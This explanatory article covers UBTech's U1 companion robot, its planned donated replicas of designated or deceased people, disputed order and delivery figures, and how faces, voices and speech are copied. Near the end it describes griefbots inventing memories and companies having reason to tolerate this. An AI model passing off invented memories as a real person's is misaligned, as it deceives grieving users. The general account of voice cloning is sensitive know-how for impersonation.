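# UBTech's U1 robot replicas of deceased or absent loved ones

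## What is the U1, and what is grief technology?

On 30 June 2026 the Chinese robot maker UBTech launched the U1, a life-size robot with silicone skin that it sells as a home companion. At the launch, the company said it would give away 100 units during the year that copy the face and voice of "designated individuals". Journalists soon took that phrase to include people who have died, and the U1 became part of a debate that had begun some years earlier about machines that imitate the dead.

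### UBTech and its companion robot

UBTech is based in Shenzhen, was founded in March 2012 and trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Chang (2026), in *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*, describes it as the world's first maker of humanoid robots (robots shaped roughly like people) to go public. Before the U1, its best-known humanoids were the Walkers, industrial machines for factory jobs such as sorting. UBTECH (2026), in its release for the launch, claims that it ranked first in the world in 2025 in both revenue and sales of full-size humanoids. The market was still tiny. 谢 (2026), in *优必选超仿生机器人亮相，预售订单破万台*, a report for the Zhejiang Daily, puts the company's full-size sales that year at 1,079 machines. MERICS's *UBTech*, a comment from a Berlin institute that studies China, cites the company's January 2026 statement that the latest Walker is at most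 half as efficient as a human worker.

The U1 is a companion robot that UBTech sells under a new consumer brand, UWORLD. It has to look right and talk well, and the company has put its effort there. The robot holds conversations, keeps eye contact, remembers what its owner has told it and can start talking without a prompt. Its skin has visible pores, blood vessels and fingerprints, as Li and Chen (2026) report in *China's UBTech launches AI-powered lifelike companion robots*, and it stays at 37°C, about human body temperature. UBTech is the only source for the claim that the software recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90 per cent accuracy. humanoid.guide's *UBTech U1 humanoid companion targets seniors and singles* notes that the coverage it drew on cites no independent test of how well the robot recognises stress, and no trial with older people.

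Reporters who met the robots at the launch had different impressions. 罗 (2026) noticed no delay in their speech and found their blinking and head-turning natural (*热点回应丨“赛博伴侣”走进现实了？*, Science and Technology Daily). 杨 and 王 (2026) noticed that there was a slight lag before the robots answered and that some faces were stiff (*机器人伴侣”订单火爆，却被吐槽“货不对板”！*, National Business Daily).

The U1 comes in two body sizes. According to Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion’* (2026), the male body is 183 cm tall and weighs 42 kg, and the female body is 168 cm tall and weighs 35.2 kg, both far lighter than most adults of their height. There are three models, and their differences matter to anyone who expects a replica to walk.

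| Model | Body | Launch price in yuan | Approximate US dollars | Walks by itself | Main market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 Lite | Partial torso | 119,800 | 17,650 | No | Homes |
| U1 Pro | Full body | 169,800 | 25,000 | No | Homes |
| U1 Ultra | Full body with powered walking | 880,000 (female), 990,000 (male) | 130,000 and 146,000 | Yes | Businesses |

The audience gasped at the prices, and within hours an online coupon took 10,000 yuan off the Pro. UBTech's founder and chief executive, Zhou Jian (James Zhou in the company's English releases), argued that 100,000 to 200,000 yuan is not too much for a robot that can do household chores, keep someone company and look attractive. The U1 does no household chores, and UBTech does not advertise it for cleaning or cooking.

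### What each model can move

Reports contradict one another on how much the robot can move. humanoid.guide's *Welcome, U1 Pro!* gives the Pro a walking speed of 4 km/h, a top speed of 5 km/h and a carrying capacity of 15 kg. UBTech's own release adds to the confusion by crediting the whole U1 series with up to 90 per cent of basic human movements, without distinguishing between models.

The better evidence suggests that the Pro cannot walk. 杨 and 王, whose newspaper covered the launch in person, write that the Pro supports neither independent walking nor housework. The model that walked on stage was the Ultra, and its gait looked mechanical. *售价百万的机器人伴侣续航只有四个小时* (杨, 2026), a short item on the technology site DoNews, also lists independent walking among the features that set the Ultra apart. Even the cheaper version of the Ultra costs about five times as much as the Pro, which would be hard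 to explain if both could walk.

The Lite and the Pro are mainly talking robotic heads on bodies that differ in how complete they are. Motors move the head, eyes and mouth. It is unclear how much the Pro's arms can move under their own power.

UBTech's headline figure for the U1 is 88 degrees of freedom, meaning 88 independent ways its joints can move. An elbow that only bends has one degree of freedom, while a shoulder has three because it can swing forwards, lift sideways and rotate. A joint counts whether it has a motor or has to be bent by hand, so the figure does not show how much the robot can move by itself. Chang writes of 88 "servo joints", which would mean 88 motorised ones, but that is hard to reconcile with a full-body model that cannot walk.

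顾 (2026), in *1.3万人抢着下单的优必选机器人 原来只卖“情绪价值”*, reports company figures that put 24 of the U1's 88 degrees of freedom in the face, leaving 64 for the rest of the body. Jiao Jichao, a UBTech vice-president, gave 罗 a slightly different count of 19 degrees of freedom, which come from servos (small motors that turn to a chosen angle) in the head and allow more than 30 fleeting expressions. An industry engineer who spoke to 谢 compared the U1 with the human body, which has roughly 200 independently moving joints, and expected the robot to be weak in its limbs and in fine handling of objects.

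Battery life drew more ridicule than the robot's inability to walk. Every model runs for about two to four hours on a charge. 严 (2026) reports in *最高卖99万，续航仅4小时？*, for the Southern Metropolis Daily, that the Pro runs for at most four hours and takes up to 90 minutes to recharge when switched off. UBTech replied that two to four hours is normal for full-size humanoids, and the market figures 严 quotes support this. The same article cites an industry forecast that home humanoids need another three to five years to reach eight hours. Short battery life matters much less for the Pro, though, because it cannot walk and also works while charging, so it can stay plugged in all day.

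A replica built on the Pro's body would therefore turn its head, blink and talk, but stay where somebody puts it. UBTech does not say in its release which model it will use for the donated copies.

### The vocabulary of simulated persons

*Grief technology* means products and services that people use in mourning. The term can include online memorial pages and apps that guide a mourner through the first months. The dispute over the U1 concerns the narrower group of products that simulate the person who died.

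The most common of these is the *griefbot*, a chatbot that imitates a dead person, usually from messages and recordings the person left. Suppose a woman uploads six years of text messages from her late father, then types that she has burnt the rice again. The griefbot replies with the nickname he used for her, tells her she never could leave a lid alone, and asks whether the car has passed its inspection. The nickname and the worry about the car come from her father's messages, but the program composed the sentences itself. If she asks what he thinks of her new flat, which he never saw, it will very likely answer that too, in the same assured tone.

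A *language model* produces such replies. This is an AI system that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It calculates how probable each option is given the text so far, picks one of the likelier ones and adds it to the text. With the father's messages as material, the likelier continuations are the ones that sound like him. The procedure itself does not distinguish what he said from what he might have said, so the model produces the answer about the flat as easily as the nickname.

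*Voice cloning* software extracts the features that make a voice recognisable, such as pitch, timbre and accent, from recordings of a person and generates new speech with them. It can read any text aloud, so a system that combines it with a language model can hold a spoken conversation in sentences the original speaker never said.

*Digital resurrection* is the broadest name for the computer simulation of a dead person, in text, voice, video or a robot body. The phrase is a metaphor that overstates what the technology does. A *robot replica* is a robot that looks, sounds and talks like one particular person, living or dead. A U1 becomes grief technology when somebody gives it the face, voice and manner of a person who has died and hands it to someone who misses that person. The ordinary U1 from the online shop is not a robot replica and has no special connection with mourning.

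### The dead, the absent and the invented

UBTech's announcement groups together situations that need separate treatment. The intended recipients of its donated robots include children who live away from a parent, elderly people on their own and families in hardship, but the announcement never mentions death. A child whose parents work in a distant city misses people who are alive, while an older adult who lives alone might equally want a copy of a late spouse or of a son who has moved abroad. The hardware could be identical in both cases, but the position of the person copied, meaning the individual whom a replica imitates, differs.

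People who have died can no longer consent or object to a replica, except through wishes they left behind. The replica can draw only on material from before the death, such as photographs and voice messages, so anything it says about later events is guesswork. Only the survivors can judge whether a remark sounds like the person, and they may disagree.

A living but absent person can do all of these things. A mother who works far from home can refuse to be replicated, sit for fresh photographs, record new sentences, and object when the replica says something she would never say. The robot might support her relationship with her child between visits or might partly displace it, so it should be compared with more calls and visits, an alternative that mourners don't have. Global Times reports that UBTech restricts the U1 to adult buyers and adult users, so a robot parent for a child would seem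 to need an exception to the company's terms.

UBTech's ordinary customers get an invented companion that isn't modeled on a real person. The Pro comes as one of two stock characters, a man named Nix or a woman named Una, and the software adapts the character's personality to the owner over time. UBTech insists that they offer companionship and are not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners. Some buyers use them for other purposes. ChinaTechNews' *UBTECH Seals Deal to Supply 400 Bionic Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that a car dealership group ordered 400 Pros in November 2026 for demonstrations and customer service. An invented companion can raise worries about dependence, privacy or loneliness, but it can't misrepresent a real person or contradict a family's memories of them.

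Accounts conflict on whether a paying customer can order a copy of a particular person. humanoid.guide relays a report that UBTech can personalise a U1 to resemble a loved one. When 顾 asked the company's official shop on the retail platform JD.com about custom faces at the time of the launch, staff replied that buyers could choose only hairstyle, clothing and make-up, and that the construction and moulds ruled out anything more in the near future. At launch, then, UBTech offered to copy a particular person only through the donation programme, and customers who paid full price got a restyled Nix or Una.

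Some people fit none of these descriptions neatly. A missing person's family does not know whether the person is alive or dead. A parent with advanced dementia is alive and perhaps in the same room, but can no longer say what a replica of their younger self gets wrong. An estranged partner is absent by choice, and a replica would override that choice. A replica of an absent person can also become a replica of a dead person without any change to its software. For example, a father might record his voice for a robot that keeps his daughter company while he works away, then die the following year.

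## What did UBTech promise, and what has it delivered?

UBTech calls its donation programme the Human-Robot Companionship Initiative. In its English launch release, the company promises to donate customized robots every year, with 100 planned for 2026. It does not mention the dead in the release, but says the robots will "recreate designated individuals" using 3D facial reconstruction, which computes the shape of a face from images, and "voiceprint-based identity replication". A voiceprint is the set of measurable features that distinguishes one person's voice from another's. UBTech says the robots will also have long-term memory and provide "structured psychological support services".

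The programme's Chinese name is more suggestive. The Securities Times (证券时报) news item *优必选U1系列线上线下订单已超1.3万台，将于9月16日开始交付* gives it as 人机伴独工程, roughly "human–machine project to accompany those who are alone". The character 独, meaning "alone" or "only", appears in the ordinary word for living alone (独居) and in 失独, the term for parents who have lost their only child.

### Two lists of recipients

In its English release, UBTech says the robots are for children who live apart from a parent, older people on their own and struggling families. Chinese accounts describe different recipients. In *优必选：一场关于“孤独与两性关系”的商业化实验*, an essay for the Economic Observer, 艾 (2026) writes that the 100 robots can copy the looks and voices of deceased relatives and friends, and that UBTech will direct the robots to older people whose children have left home, families who have lost an only child, and families of martyrs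 (people the state has officially honoured for dying in its service). KrASIA's *UBTech’s UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home* lists the same groups in English but describes the robots only as able to recreate "a designated likeness".

| Group | UBTECH's English release | 艾 | KrASIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children growing up apart from one or both parents | Yes | No | No |
| Older adults living alone | Yes | No | No |
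| Older people whose children have left home | No | Yes | Yes |
| Families facing difficult circumstances | Yes | No | No |
| Families who have lost an only child | No | Yes | Yes |
| Families of officially recognized martyrs | No | Yes | Yes |

The lists don't strictly contradict each other, because all three are open-ended ("including", or 等, "and so on"). They also overlap more than they appear to in the table, since many older people whose children have left home live alone, and a bereaved family is in difficult circumstances. KrASIA's account of the technology follows the release almost phrase for phrase, so it is probably based on a Chinese text from the company. If so, UBTech itself chose bereaved families as recipients and used vaguer words for readers abroad. The explicit statement that the robots copy the dead still comes from 艾.

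This reading is reasonable for at least two of the groups. Couples who lost their only child, born under China's one-child policy, have no other son or daughter to designate. A martyr's family could ask for a copy of a living person, but it is hard to see why UBTech would single out such families for that. The case is weaker for older people whose children have moved away. They might want a copy of a late husband or wife, or of a daughter who is alive and working in Shanghai.

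Children are the first group on the English list, but only adults may buy or use a U1. 羊城晚报's *仅限成年人购买及使用，“机器人伴侣”的目标受众到底是谁？* (2026), a Yangcheng Evening News report from two weeks before the launch, found no other clear rule for purchasers. A donation is not a purchase, so UBTech could easily waive the limit on buyers, but a child who talks to the robot would still be using it. UBTech might exempt donated units, or give them to a grandparent and expect the child to talk to the robot under supervision. It doesn't say in the release whether it will do either.

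UBTech also names no charity, hospital or public body that would choose the recipients, and does not explain how to apply. It does not say who may choose the person to be copied, or whether anyone checks that this person agreed. The company did set up an ethics committee at the same launch event. According to 罗, it also appointed Yan Jianguo, who heads a legal committee of one of China's minor political parties, as chief expert of a legal advisory panel, and it hopes that outside experts will review its products independently. Yan admitted that regulating humanoid robots by law was new to the panel too. Neither 罗 nor the Securities Times mentions any review of the donation programme.

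In its release, UBTech justifies the programme by saying that China has more than 90 million adults living alone and 118 million older people whose children have left home. It adds, without giving a source, that an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of people living alone meet the clinical criteria for a mental disorder. One hundred robots could make no measurable difference at this scale. At the list price of the U1 Pro, the middle model, they would be worth about 17 million yuan, less than 1 per cent of UBTech's 2025 revenue, though an individual face would add to the cost of each. 杨 and 王 mention the donations among the company's efforts to open up a market, alongside a separate factory and a batch of agreements with businesses, and that seems a fair description of what the programme does for UBTech.

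### "Love is eternal"

艾 reports that the theme of the launch event was 爱是永恒, "love is eternal". UBTech had been using romance to sell the robot for some weeks. In the DoNews column *优必选打起“感情牌”，赛博情感陪伴是一门好生意吗？*, 阿尔法工场 (2026) notes that the company deliberately dated the founding of UWORLD to 20 May, which Chinese couples celebrate because the digits five, two, zero sound a little like "I love you" in Mandarin. At the launch, one robot danced with a human partner to *La La Land*, and another reminded a grandfather to take his medicine.

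The strongest phrases came from Michael Tam (谭旻), UBTech's chief brand officer and the general manager of UWORLD. *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026), an AFP report published in India by Deccan Chronicle, attributes "endless love" and "will never betray you" to him. Tam also presents the product more soberly. *“陪伴型”超仿生人形机器人首发订单量破万* (刁, 2026), a report for the China Science Daily, quotes him describing human–robot companionship as a new answer to mental health problems and forecasting that the Chinese market for such robots will grow from tens of billions of yuan to trillions between 2026 and 2036.

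These slogans advertised the whole U1 range. A promise never to betray the owner is easy to keep for an ordinary U1, since the robot has no other relationships. But "love is eternal" would sound like a claim about the son if it were attached to a copy of someone's dead son. UBTech has not made that claim, but it announced the slogan and the donations at the same event, so readers could easily connect the two.

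UBTech's official store on JD.com was much less romantic, describing the U1 to 杨 and 王 as an emotional companion that looks lifelike, moves its head and neck, makes facial expressions, holds conversations and is linked to an animated character in a phone app. The company soon became more careful. On 4 July, two industry bodies called on makers of companion humanoids to build safety and ethical requirements into every stage of their work, including advertising. 张 (2026) reports in the Beijing News article *99万机器人续航撑不过一晚？* that UBTech endorsed the appeal the same day. Two days later, it denied that the robots are romantic partners.

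### Can a customer order a copy of a real person?

Before the launch, customers had some reason to expect to choose a face. The National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) article *机器人伴侣来了！10天预售3800台 搭载养成系情感大模型* (13 June 2026) lists "multi-dimensional" customization of appearance among the U1's selling points, along with plans to license existing characters. Some players of romance games hoped to buy a life-size version of a favourite character. Others worried that customization would produce robots closely resembling real people, in a legal grey area.

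At the launch, UBTech presented neither licensed characters nor made-to-order faces. One would-be buyer, whom 杨 and 王 call Xiao Shi, had wanted a character from a game she often played and had been willing to pay around 150,000 yuan, close to the actual price. She said the finished product did not appeal to her at all. The JD.com shop was offering a choice of hairstyle, clothing and make-up, as the earlier answer to 顾 shows.

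Some foreign coverage could easily leave the opposite impression, that any customer can order a U1 with the face of someone they know. Tom's Guide's *Meet the mass-produced humanoid robot that wants to steal your face* anticipates the shock of talking to a U1 "while it wears the face of someone you actually know", and embeds a video that calls the robots fully customizable. The article covers the three retail models and their prices before it mentions the donations.

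Manufacturing probably explains the difference between the shop and the donation programme. UBTech can make more than two faces. TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026) reports that more than 50 models were on show at the launch, with different body types and heights from 1.60 to 1.85 metres. But building a varied set of exhibits is very different from making thousands of robots to individual order. Zhou Jian, the chief executive, told 罗 that making lifelike, customized robots for customers who each want something different emotionally was extremely challenging for a manufacturer. The company is trying to standardise production, for instance by having machines insert the eyebrows and eyelashes that workers used to implant by hand, whereas each replica needs its own face. UBTech might be able to make a hundred replicas slowly and give them away, even if it could not offer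 one to every customer.

UBTech has not announced a retail price for a copy of a real person, which model it would build one on, or any proof of permission a buyer would have to provide. Proof of permission would matter most if the company ever opened the service to the public. Wu Zewei, a bank researcher whom 杨 and 王 interviewed, warned that custom faces could infringe people's rights to their own likeness and feed an illicit trade, and called for strict checks on each request.

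### What the 13,361 orders amount to

UBTech opened pre-orders on JD.com on 2 June, before announcing a price. Customers paid a refundable deposit of 3,000 yuan. By the evening of 12 June the shop's counter showed nearly 4,000 pre-orders, and the National Business Daily calculated that the company already held more than 10 million yuan in deposits. The paper also questioned how many customers would pay in full.

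Shortly before the launch, UBTech published a figure of "more than 5,000" orders. On stage on 30 June, Zhou said he had just learned that orders had passed 11,000. About half an hour later, Tam announced more than 13,000. The company's precise figure is 13,361 across all online and offline channels. *优必选CEO周剑：超仿生人形机器人订单破万* (王, 2026), a news flash sent out during the event, compared the claim with UBTech's 1,079 sales in the whole of 2025.

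Outsiders can check only part of the 13,361 claimed orders. Two days after the launch, 杨 and 王 found 5,537 reservations for the U1 Pro on the JD.com page. The Lite and the Ultra were not yet on sale online. The remaining orders, roughly 7,800 or well over half, must have come through channels without a public counter. They could include binding contracts with hotels, care homes or dealers, or mere expressions of interest from businesses. humanoid.guide's *UBTECH unveils UWORLD U1 humanoids with claimed 13,361 orders* notes that the company's release does not separate paid, refundable and binding orders.

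Even the visible reservations were a weak commitment. The deposit was less than 2 per cent of the Pro's price, and customers who reserved in June did so without knowing that price. They could still withdraw at no cost. The balance fell due on 16 July, and customers who paid it gave up the usual right in Chinese online shopping to return goods within seven days without a reason. UBTech does not appear to have published how many paid, which would show how many people wanted a U1 at its actual price. A summary carried with 艾's essay at the end of July stated that growth in pre-orders had slowed sharply.

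### Deliveries since September

UBTech planned to ship the first robots on 16 September and to try to fill all the orders by the end of 2026. According to 阿尔法工场, executives said at the launch that the company must deliver 10,000 robots that year and had built a new factory in Shenzhen to do so. Zhou spoke of reaching a production capacity of 50,000. Delivering 10,000 robots in the 107 days from 16 September to the end of December would mean about 93 a day, whereas UBTech sold about three full-size humanoids a day in 2025.

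There was little sign of that pace in September. Reports circulated that the company had postponed delivery of the U1 Pro to 30 November. *仿生机器人交付延期？优必选回应：已经开始交付* (杨, 2026), another National Business Daily item, carried conflicting accounts on 28 September. Customer service at the JD.com shop said the robot was still on pre-sale and had not been delivered. UBTech's spokespeople said the reports were wrong and that the company had begun delivering in batches, in order of booking. They did not say how many robots had been delivered or to whom. Both accounts could be true if the first robots went to customers outside JD.com, or the shop's staff may have had outdated information.

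In November the company announced two large deals in three days. The first, on 9 November, was with a subsidiary of China Telecom, the state-owned phone operator. The partners aim to reach more than 100,000 lifelike humanoids, wheeled humanoids and other devices over three years. The 21st Century Business Herald's *优必选发力仿生机器人，三天两签渠道大单* (2026) treats this as a target that depends on later demand. It also reports that the U1 had not reached mass production in the first half of 2026, when the factory robot Walker S2 brought in most of UBTech's income from full-size humanoids. The article cites an earlier remark by the company vice-president, Jiao Jichao, that humanoid robots were at least eight to ten years away from entering the home. That remark is hard to reconcile with a plan to put thousands of them in homes by Christmas.

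The second deal, on 11 November, was firmer. UBTech is to deliver 400 U1 Pros to the luxury car dealership chain Yongda before the end of the year. UBTech described this as the first large order it had disclosed for its lifelike humanoids, according to 金融界's *优必选与永达汽车签约 400台U1 Pro订单金额超6500万元* (2026). So either UBTech had not named the large business customers among the 13,361 orders announced in June, or there were few of them. Yongda's robots will add to the number delivered, but they will stand in showrooms, so their use there won't show how well a U1 works in a home.

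A less flattering estimate appeared a week later in 中财网's *优必选首获消费级大单 渠道跑通但交付成关键胜负手* (2026), a short item on a finance site that summarises a research note from an unnamed broker or bank. According to the note, Yongda's 400 robots are 20 to 27 per cent of the most that UBTech can deliver in the year, which implies a ceiling of roughly 1,500 to 2,000. The reasons given are that too many pieces of artificial skin fail inspection, the supply of custom servo motors is unstable, and a factory in Guangxi has started late. An anonymous note reported second-hand is weak evidence, but if it is even roughly right, by the end of 2026 UBTech will have filled at most about 15 per cent of the orders it claimed in June.

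As of early December 2026, UBTech has not said how many U1s it has delivered, and no published account by a household that has lived with one has come to light. No public report documents a donated replica, names a family chosen to receive one, or shows a face that UBTech has copied for the programme. Unreported donations are possible, since a bereaved family may well prefer to keep such a gift private. The company has until 31 December to hand over the hundred replicas it planned to donate in 2026.

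## How can a robot be made to resemble a particular person?

To copy a person, UBTech has to reproduce a face, a voice and a manner of talking, then make them work together in one machine. In its release, the company lists face reconstruction, voiceprint copying and "emotion-driven interaction models" with a dedicated long-term memory. It does not explain how any of these work, or how many photographs, recordings or messages a family would have to supply. Researchers have published well-known methods for all three tasks, and UBTech probably uses some version of them.

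*最高99万！优必选机器人卖爆，但实机有落差* (丁, 2026), an article for the finance outlet 雷达财经, reports that UBTech's website advertises a high-end custom service based on data about a person's appearance and voice. The trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) describes the U1's appearance as fully customizable and warns that a buyer could in theory order the face of a celebrity or a relative. Both reports conflict with the JD.com shop's answer that the moulds rule out custom faces. UBTech may sell the custom service outside the shop, or it may only hope to offer it.

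Someone's appearance is easy to record if they can sit in front of a scanner. The dead have usually left only photographs and perhaps some video, so software has to work out the three-dimensional shape of the face from those images.

### From photographs to a face

One photograph cannot settle the shape of a face, because many different solid faces would look the same from a single angle. The standard solution is to start from what human faces have in common. Volker Blanz and Thomas Vetter published the classic version, the 3D morphable model, in 1999. They scanned 200 heads with a laser, calculated the average face, and then calculated the main ways in which the scanned faces departed from it. Each of these patterns of variation is a component. The model describes a new face as the average plus a certain amount of each component:

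face = average face + w₁ × component 1 + w₂ × component 2 + …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on can be positive or negative. Suppose the average face has a nose 35 mm wide and a jaw 110 mm wide. One unit of component 1 adds 2 mm to the nose and 3 mm to the jaw, and one unit of component 2 adds 1 mm to the nose but subtracts 2 mm from the jaw. A face with weights of 1.5 and −1 then has a nose of 35 + 3 − 1 = 37 mm and a jaw of 110 + 4.5 + 2 = 116.5 mm. Real models apply the same calculation to thousands of points on the surface, with dozens or hundreds of components.

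To fit the model to photographs, the software first finds landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. It starts with an estimated set of weights and a camera position, calculates what that face would look like in the picture, and measures how far its landmarks are from those in the photograph. Then it adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch and repeats the process. If there are several photographs, the same shape must fit them all, while the expression, lighting and camera position can change from one to the next. Newer systems use a neural network to estimate the weights in a single step, but many still describe the face in the same way.

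The software also adds a penalty for weights that take the face far from the average. Without it, a blurred snapshot could produce a grotesque face that happens to match the blur. But where the photographs contain little information, the penalty pulls the result towards the average. If a family photographed a woman only from the front, her replica will have a rather ordinary profile, whatever her real one was like.

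On a common test of reconstructing a face from one photograph, the better methods have a median error of about a millimetre. An error of that size matters a good deal at the edge of an eyelid, and relatives are far more sensitive than strangers to small differences in a familiar face. The test also doesn't measure errors in overall size, because the testers rescale each reconstruction before they measure it. In a photograph, a small head near the camera can look the same as a larger head further away. To build a head of the right size, UBTech would need something of known size in the picture, such as a pair of glasses that the family still has.

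Better data on 3D faces would help. Xinhua's *Chinese scientists enable more realistic digital humans* (2026) reports on a new high-precision database of 3D faces and a related advance in modelling individuals. According to the article, large and accurately labelled sets of 3D faces are scarce, so most programs that locate landmarks on a 3D face rely on flat images or unrealistic artificial faces. There is no sign that UBTech uses this database.

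### From a face to a moving head

To turn the finished computer model into a head, makers usually print or carve the shape, take a mould from it, cast the skin in silicone, then paint it and implant the hair. UBTech has not described how it would do this for a particular person. *不做家务、只陪聊天，最高99万元的仿生机器人真要进家了* (赵, 2026), an article on the news site ifeng, reports that the company models its standard skin in three layers and uses an oily material to imitate the feel of real skin. Outside designers did the robots' make-up for the launch, and staff asked visitors not to touch the faces because the colour would rub off.

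Making the face move is harder than making it look right in a photograph. Jiao Jichao, who runs UBTech's robotics research institute, told 罗 that the head alone contains 2,000 to 3,000 parts, about 60 to 70 per cent as many as the entire Walker S2 factory robot. The motors pull on rubbery skin that does not stretch in proportion, so turning a motor twice as far may not move the corner of the mouth twice as far. Jiao's team collected a large amount of data on how motor movements change the skin's shape and used it to train software that gives every unit the same expressions.

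That approach suits a factory that makes thousands of copies of Nix and Una. A replica of someone else would have differently shaped cheeks and lips over the same motors, so UBTech would probably have to repeat at least part of the calibration for each one. If the person's eyes were closer together or their jaw shorter than the mechanism allows, UBTech would also have to decide whether to change the mechanism. Changing only the skin would save a lot of work but make the replica look somewhat less like the person.

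People also recognise their relatives by how their faces move, such as a smile that starts on one side. Jiao says that UBTech generates large numbers of digital humans in a simulator and uses them to teach the robot which expressions go with which speech. It does this partly to avoid collecting data from customers. A standard U1's smile is therefore learned from simulated people. UBTech could adjust it for a replica if the family had good video of the person talking, but it has not said whether it will.

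A replica built on the U1 Pro may be unable to copy a person's movements below the neck, such as waving, shrugging or reaching for somebody's hand. *Beyond a Machine*, a post on a shop's blog, divides the Pro's 88 degrees of freedom into 24 active and 64 passive ones, and puts five of the active ones in the neck. Jiao counts 19 degrees of freedom in the head, so the head and neck would account for all 24, and somebody would have to bend the joints in the arms, hands and legs by hand. A shop's blog is a weak source, but what visitors saw at the launch supports it. 赵 describes the Lite and Pro as seated models with soft joints that other people arrange. 唐辰同学 (2026), in *99万的AI伴侣只卖给成年人，优必选先给自己出难题*, writes that most of the robots on display could only turn their heads slightly.

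The robot's build would usually be wrong as well. The two standard frames are 168 cm and 183 cm tall, while Chinese women aged 18 to 44 average about 158 cm and men about 170 cm. Height is less obvious in a robot that stays seated, and UBTech has shown models of other sizes. But the intended recipients include families who have lost an only child, and both standard frames are too tall to resemble a nine-year-old.

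### From recordings to a voice

Most voice cloning systems separate what someone says from how that person sounds. In one common design, a program called a speaker encoder turns a recording into a fixed-length list of numbers, often a few hundred. Developers train the encoder on recordings of thousands of speakers until it produces similar lists for the same person and dissimilar lists for different people. A second program, the speech generator, uses the list to turn a written sentence into speech in a matching voice. UBTech's term "voiceprint-based" fits this design well, since the list is a kind of voiceprint, but the company has not confirmed that its system works this way.

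Newer systems can skip the separate encoder. The developer gives the generator a short recording, and the generator continues in the same voice. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, which needed only a three-second sample because it had already trained on 60,000 hours of English speech by other people. The sample only had to indicate what kind of voice to produce. In 2024 Microsoft reported that a successor, VALL-E 2, had matched human recordings on two standard sets of test sentences.

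Researchers usually measure the likeness by running the real and the artificial recording through a speaker encoder and comparing the two lists of numbers. The common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists. The top line multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths so only their direction counts. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. A score of 1 means the lists point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. VALL-E scored about 0.58 in its main test, against 0.34 for an earlier system. Real recordings of the same speaker scored only about 0.75, because a person's voice varies from one sentence to the next.

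A high score is weaker evidence of likeness than it seems. The encoder was trained to tell thousands of strangers apart, and it can do that from pitch and timbre. It may make little use of details a daughter would notice at once, such as where her mother paused or how she laughed. Researchers also ask listeners to rate the voices, but these listeners have usually never met the speaker.

Families have accepted fairly rough copies of a voice. Walsh (2023) reports from eastern China that a father, Seakoo Wu, laid his phone on his son's gravestone and played a message in the student's voice. The voice was slightly robotic, and the son had never spoken the words. Voice cloning has improved a good deal since then, but UBTech does not appear to have released a sample of any voice it has copied.

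### From messages to conversation

UBTech calls the U1's language model Resonance-LM and says it designed the model for long-term companionship. A developer can make such a model talk like a particular person by putting that person's writing into the prompt, searching it for relevant passages during the conversation, or training the model further on it. Many systems combine these methods. UBTech has not said which it uses for replicas.

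Prompting is the simplest method. The developer writes instructions ("You are Mei, a retired teacher; you call your daughter Little Bean") and adds examples of the person's real messages. The language model then imitates their style. Many current models accept prompts of several hundred thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word), so all of an ordinary person's messages may fit. Long prompts cost more to process and delay the answer, which matters in a spoken conversation.

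Retrieval gives the model much less text to process. The system stores all the messages and, whenever the user speaks, looks for the few closest in meaning and adds only those to the prompt. If the daughter mentions her driving test, the system might find a message in which her mother wrote about failing her own, and the reply can then include that real detail. Retrieval works badly when the useful message uses quite different words, or when the right answer depends on a pattern that appears only across hundreds of messages.

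In further training, the developer gives the model thousands of exchanges and adjusts its internal numbers to make the person's real replies more probable. This can capture habits that are hard to put into instructions, such as very short answers or a particular way of changing the subject. It is less reliable for facts, so a model that picks up the mother's tone from a few thousand messages may still get her brother's name wrong.

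A companion robot also has to store what happens after it arrives, which UBTech's U1 does with a system called Agent Memory OS. Chen Songqing, the founder of a technology company in Guangzhou, told 每日经济新闻 that an ordinary language model treats each conversation as new, while the U1's memory is in essence a retrieval system that runs continuously, with the user's emotional reactions fed back into it. Chen does not work for UBTech, so this is an informed guess. *Beyond a Machine* adds that the memory combines a map of the home with family relationships, dates and the owner's preferences. Customers could start talking to a digital version of their robot in a phone app from 15 July, and UBTech would later transfer those memories to the robot. The character is therefore largely separate from the body, and a family could in principle test a replica's conversation on a phone before anyone casts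 its face.

The memory described so far covers the owner's life. A replica also needs a record of the life of the person it copies, and that record can only contain what somebody wrote down, recorded or told the developer.

A griefbot invents memories where the record has gaps, for the same reason that it will give an opinion of a flat the dead father never saw. Suppose the daughter asks, "Do you remember when we got lost at the beach?" and none of the messages mentions a beach. In the text the model learned from, a parent asked this usually says yes and adds something about the heat or the ice cream, so the model will often do the same. The daughter's question also supplies the facts that make the answer convincing.

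Developers can reduce the problem by instructing the model to say when it has no record of an event, or by blocking any claim about the past that the retrieved records do not support. Both measures make the replica less like the person. The real mother would have remembered the beach, so a copy that keeps saying it has no record of family holidays is a poor imitation of her. A company that wants a lifelike replica therefore has a reason to tolerate some invented memories.

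When a robot stores new conversations, a detail it invented can become a lasting part of its memory. Suppose a robot modeled on someone's mother makes up a detail about ice cream while talking about a day at the beach. If the system saves that conversation, it may retrieve the ice cream a month later as something the mother said. Unless the developer labels which entries come from the mother and which from the software, the two become hard to tell apart.

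### Working from one mother's records

Suppose a daughter wants a replica of her dead mother on the body of a U1 Pro, and her mother left 20 photographs, three minutes of voicemail and 5,000 text messages. At about 15 tokens each, the messages total 75,000 tokens, or roughly 56,000 English words.

| Feature | What she left | What software could recover | What it would have to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
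| Shape of the face | 20 photographs | A good likeness from the angles in the photographs | Any angle that is missing, and the exact size of the head |
| Expressions | The same photographs | A handful of held expressions | How her face moved from one to the next |
| Voice | 3 minutes of voicemail | Pitch, timbre and accent | Laughter, anger, whispering and singing |
| Choice of words | 5,000 messages | Nicknames, favourite phrases and usual topics | How she talked aloud, or to anyone but her daughter |
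| Memories and opinions | The same messages | Events and views that she wrote about | Everything else |
| Gait and touch | Nothing | Nothing | All of it |

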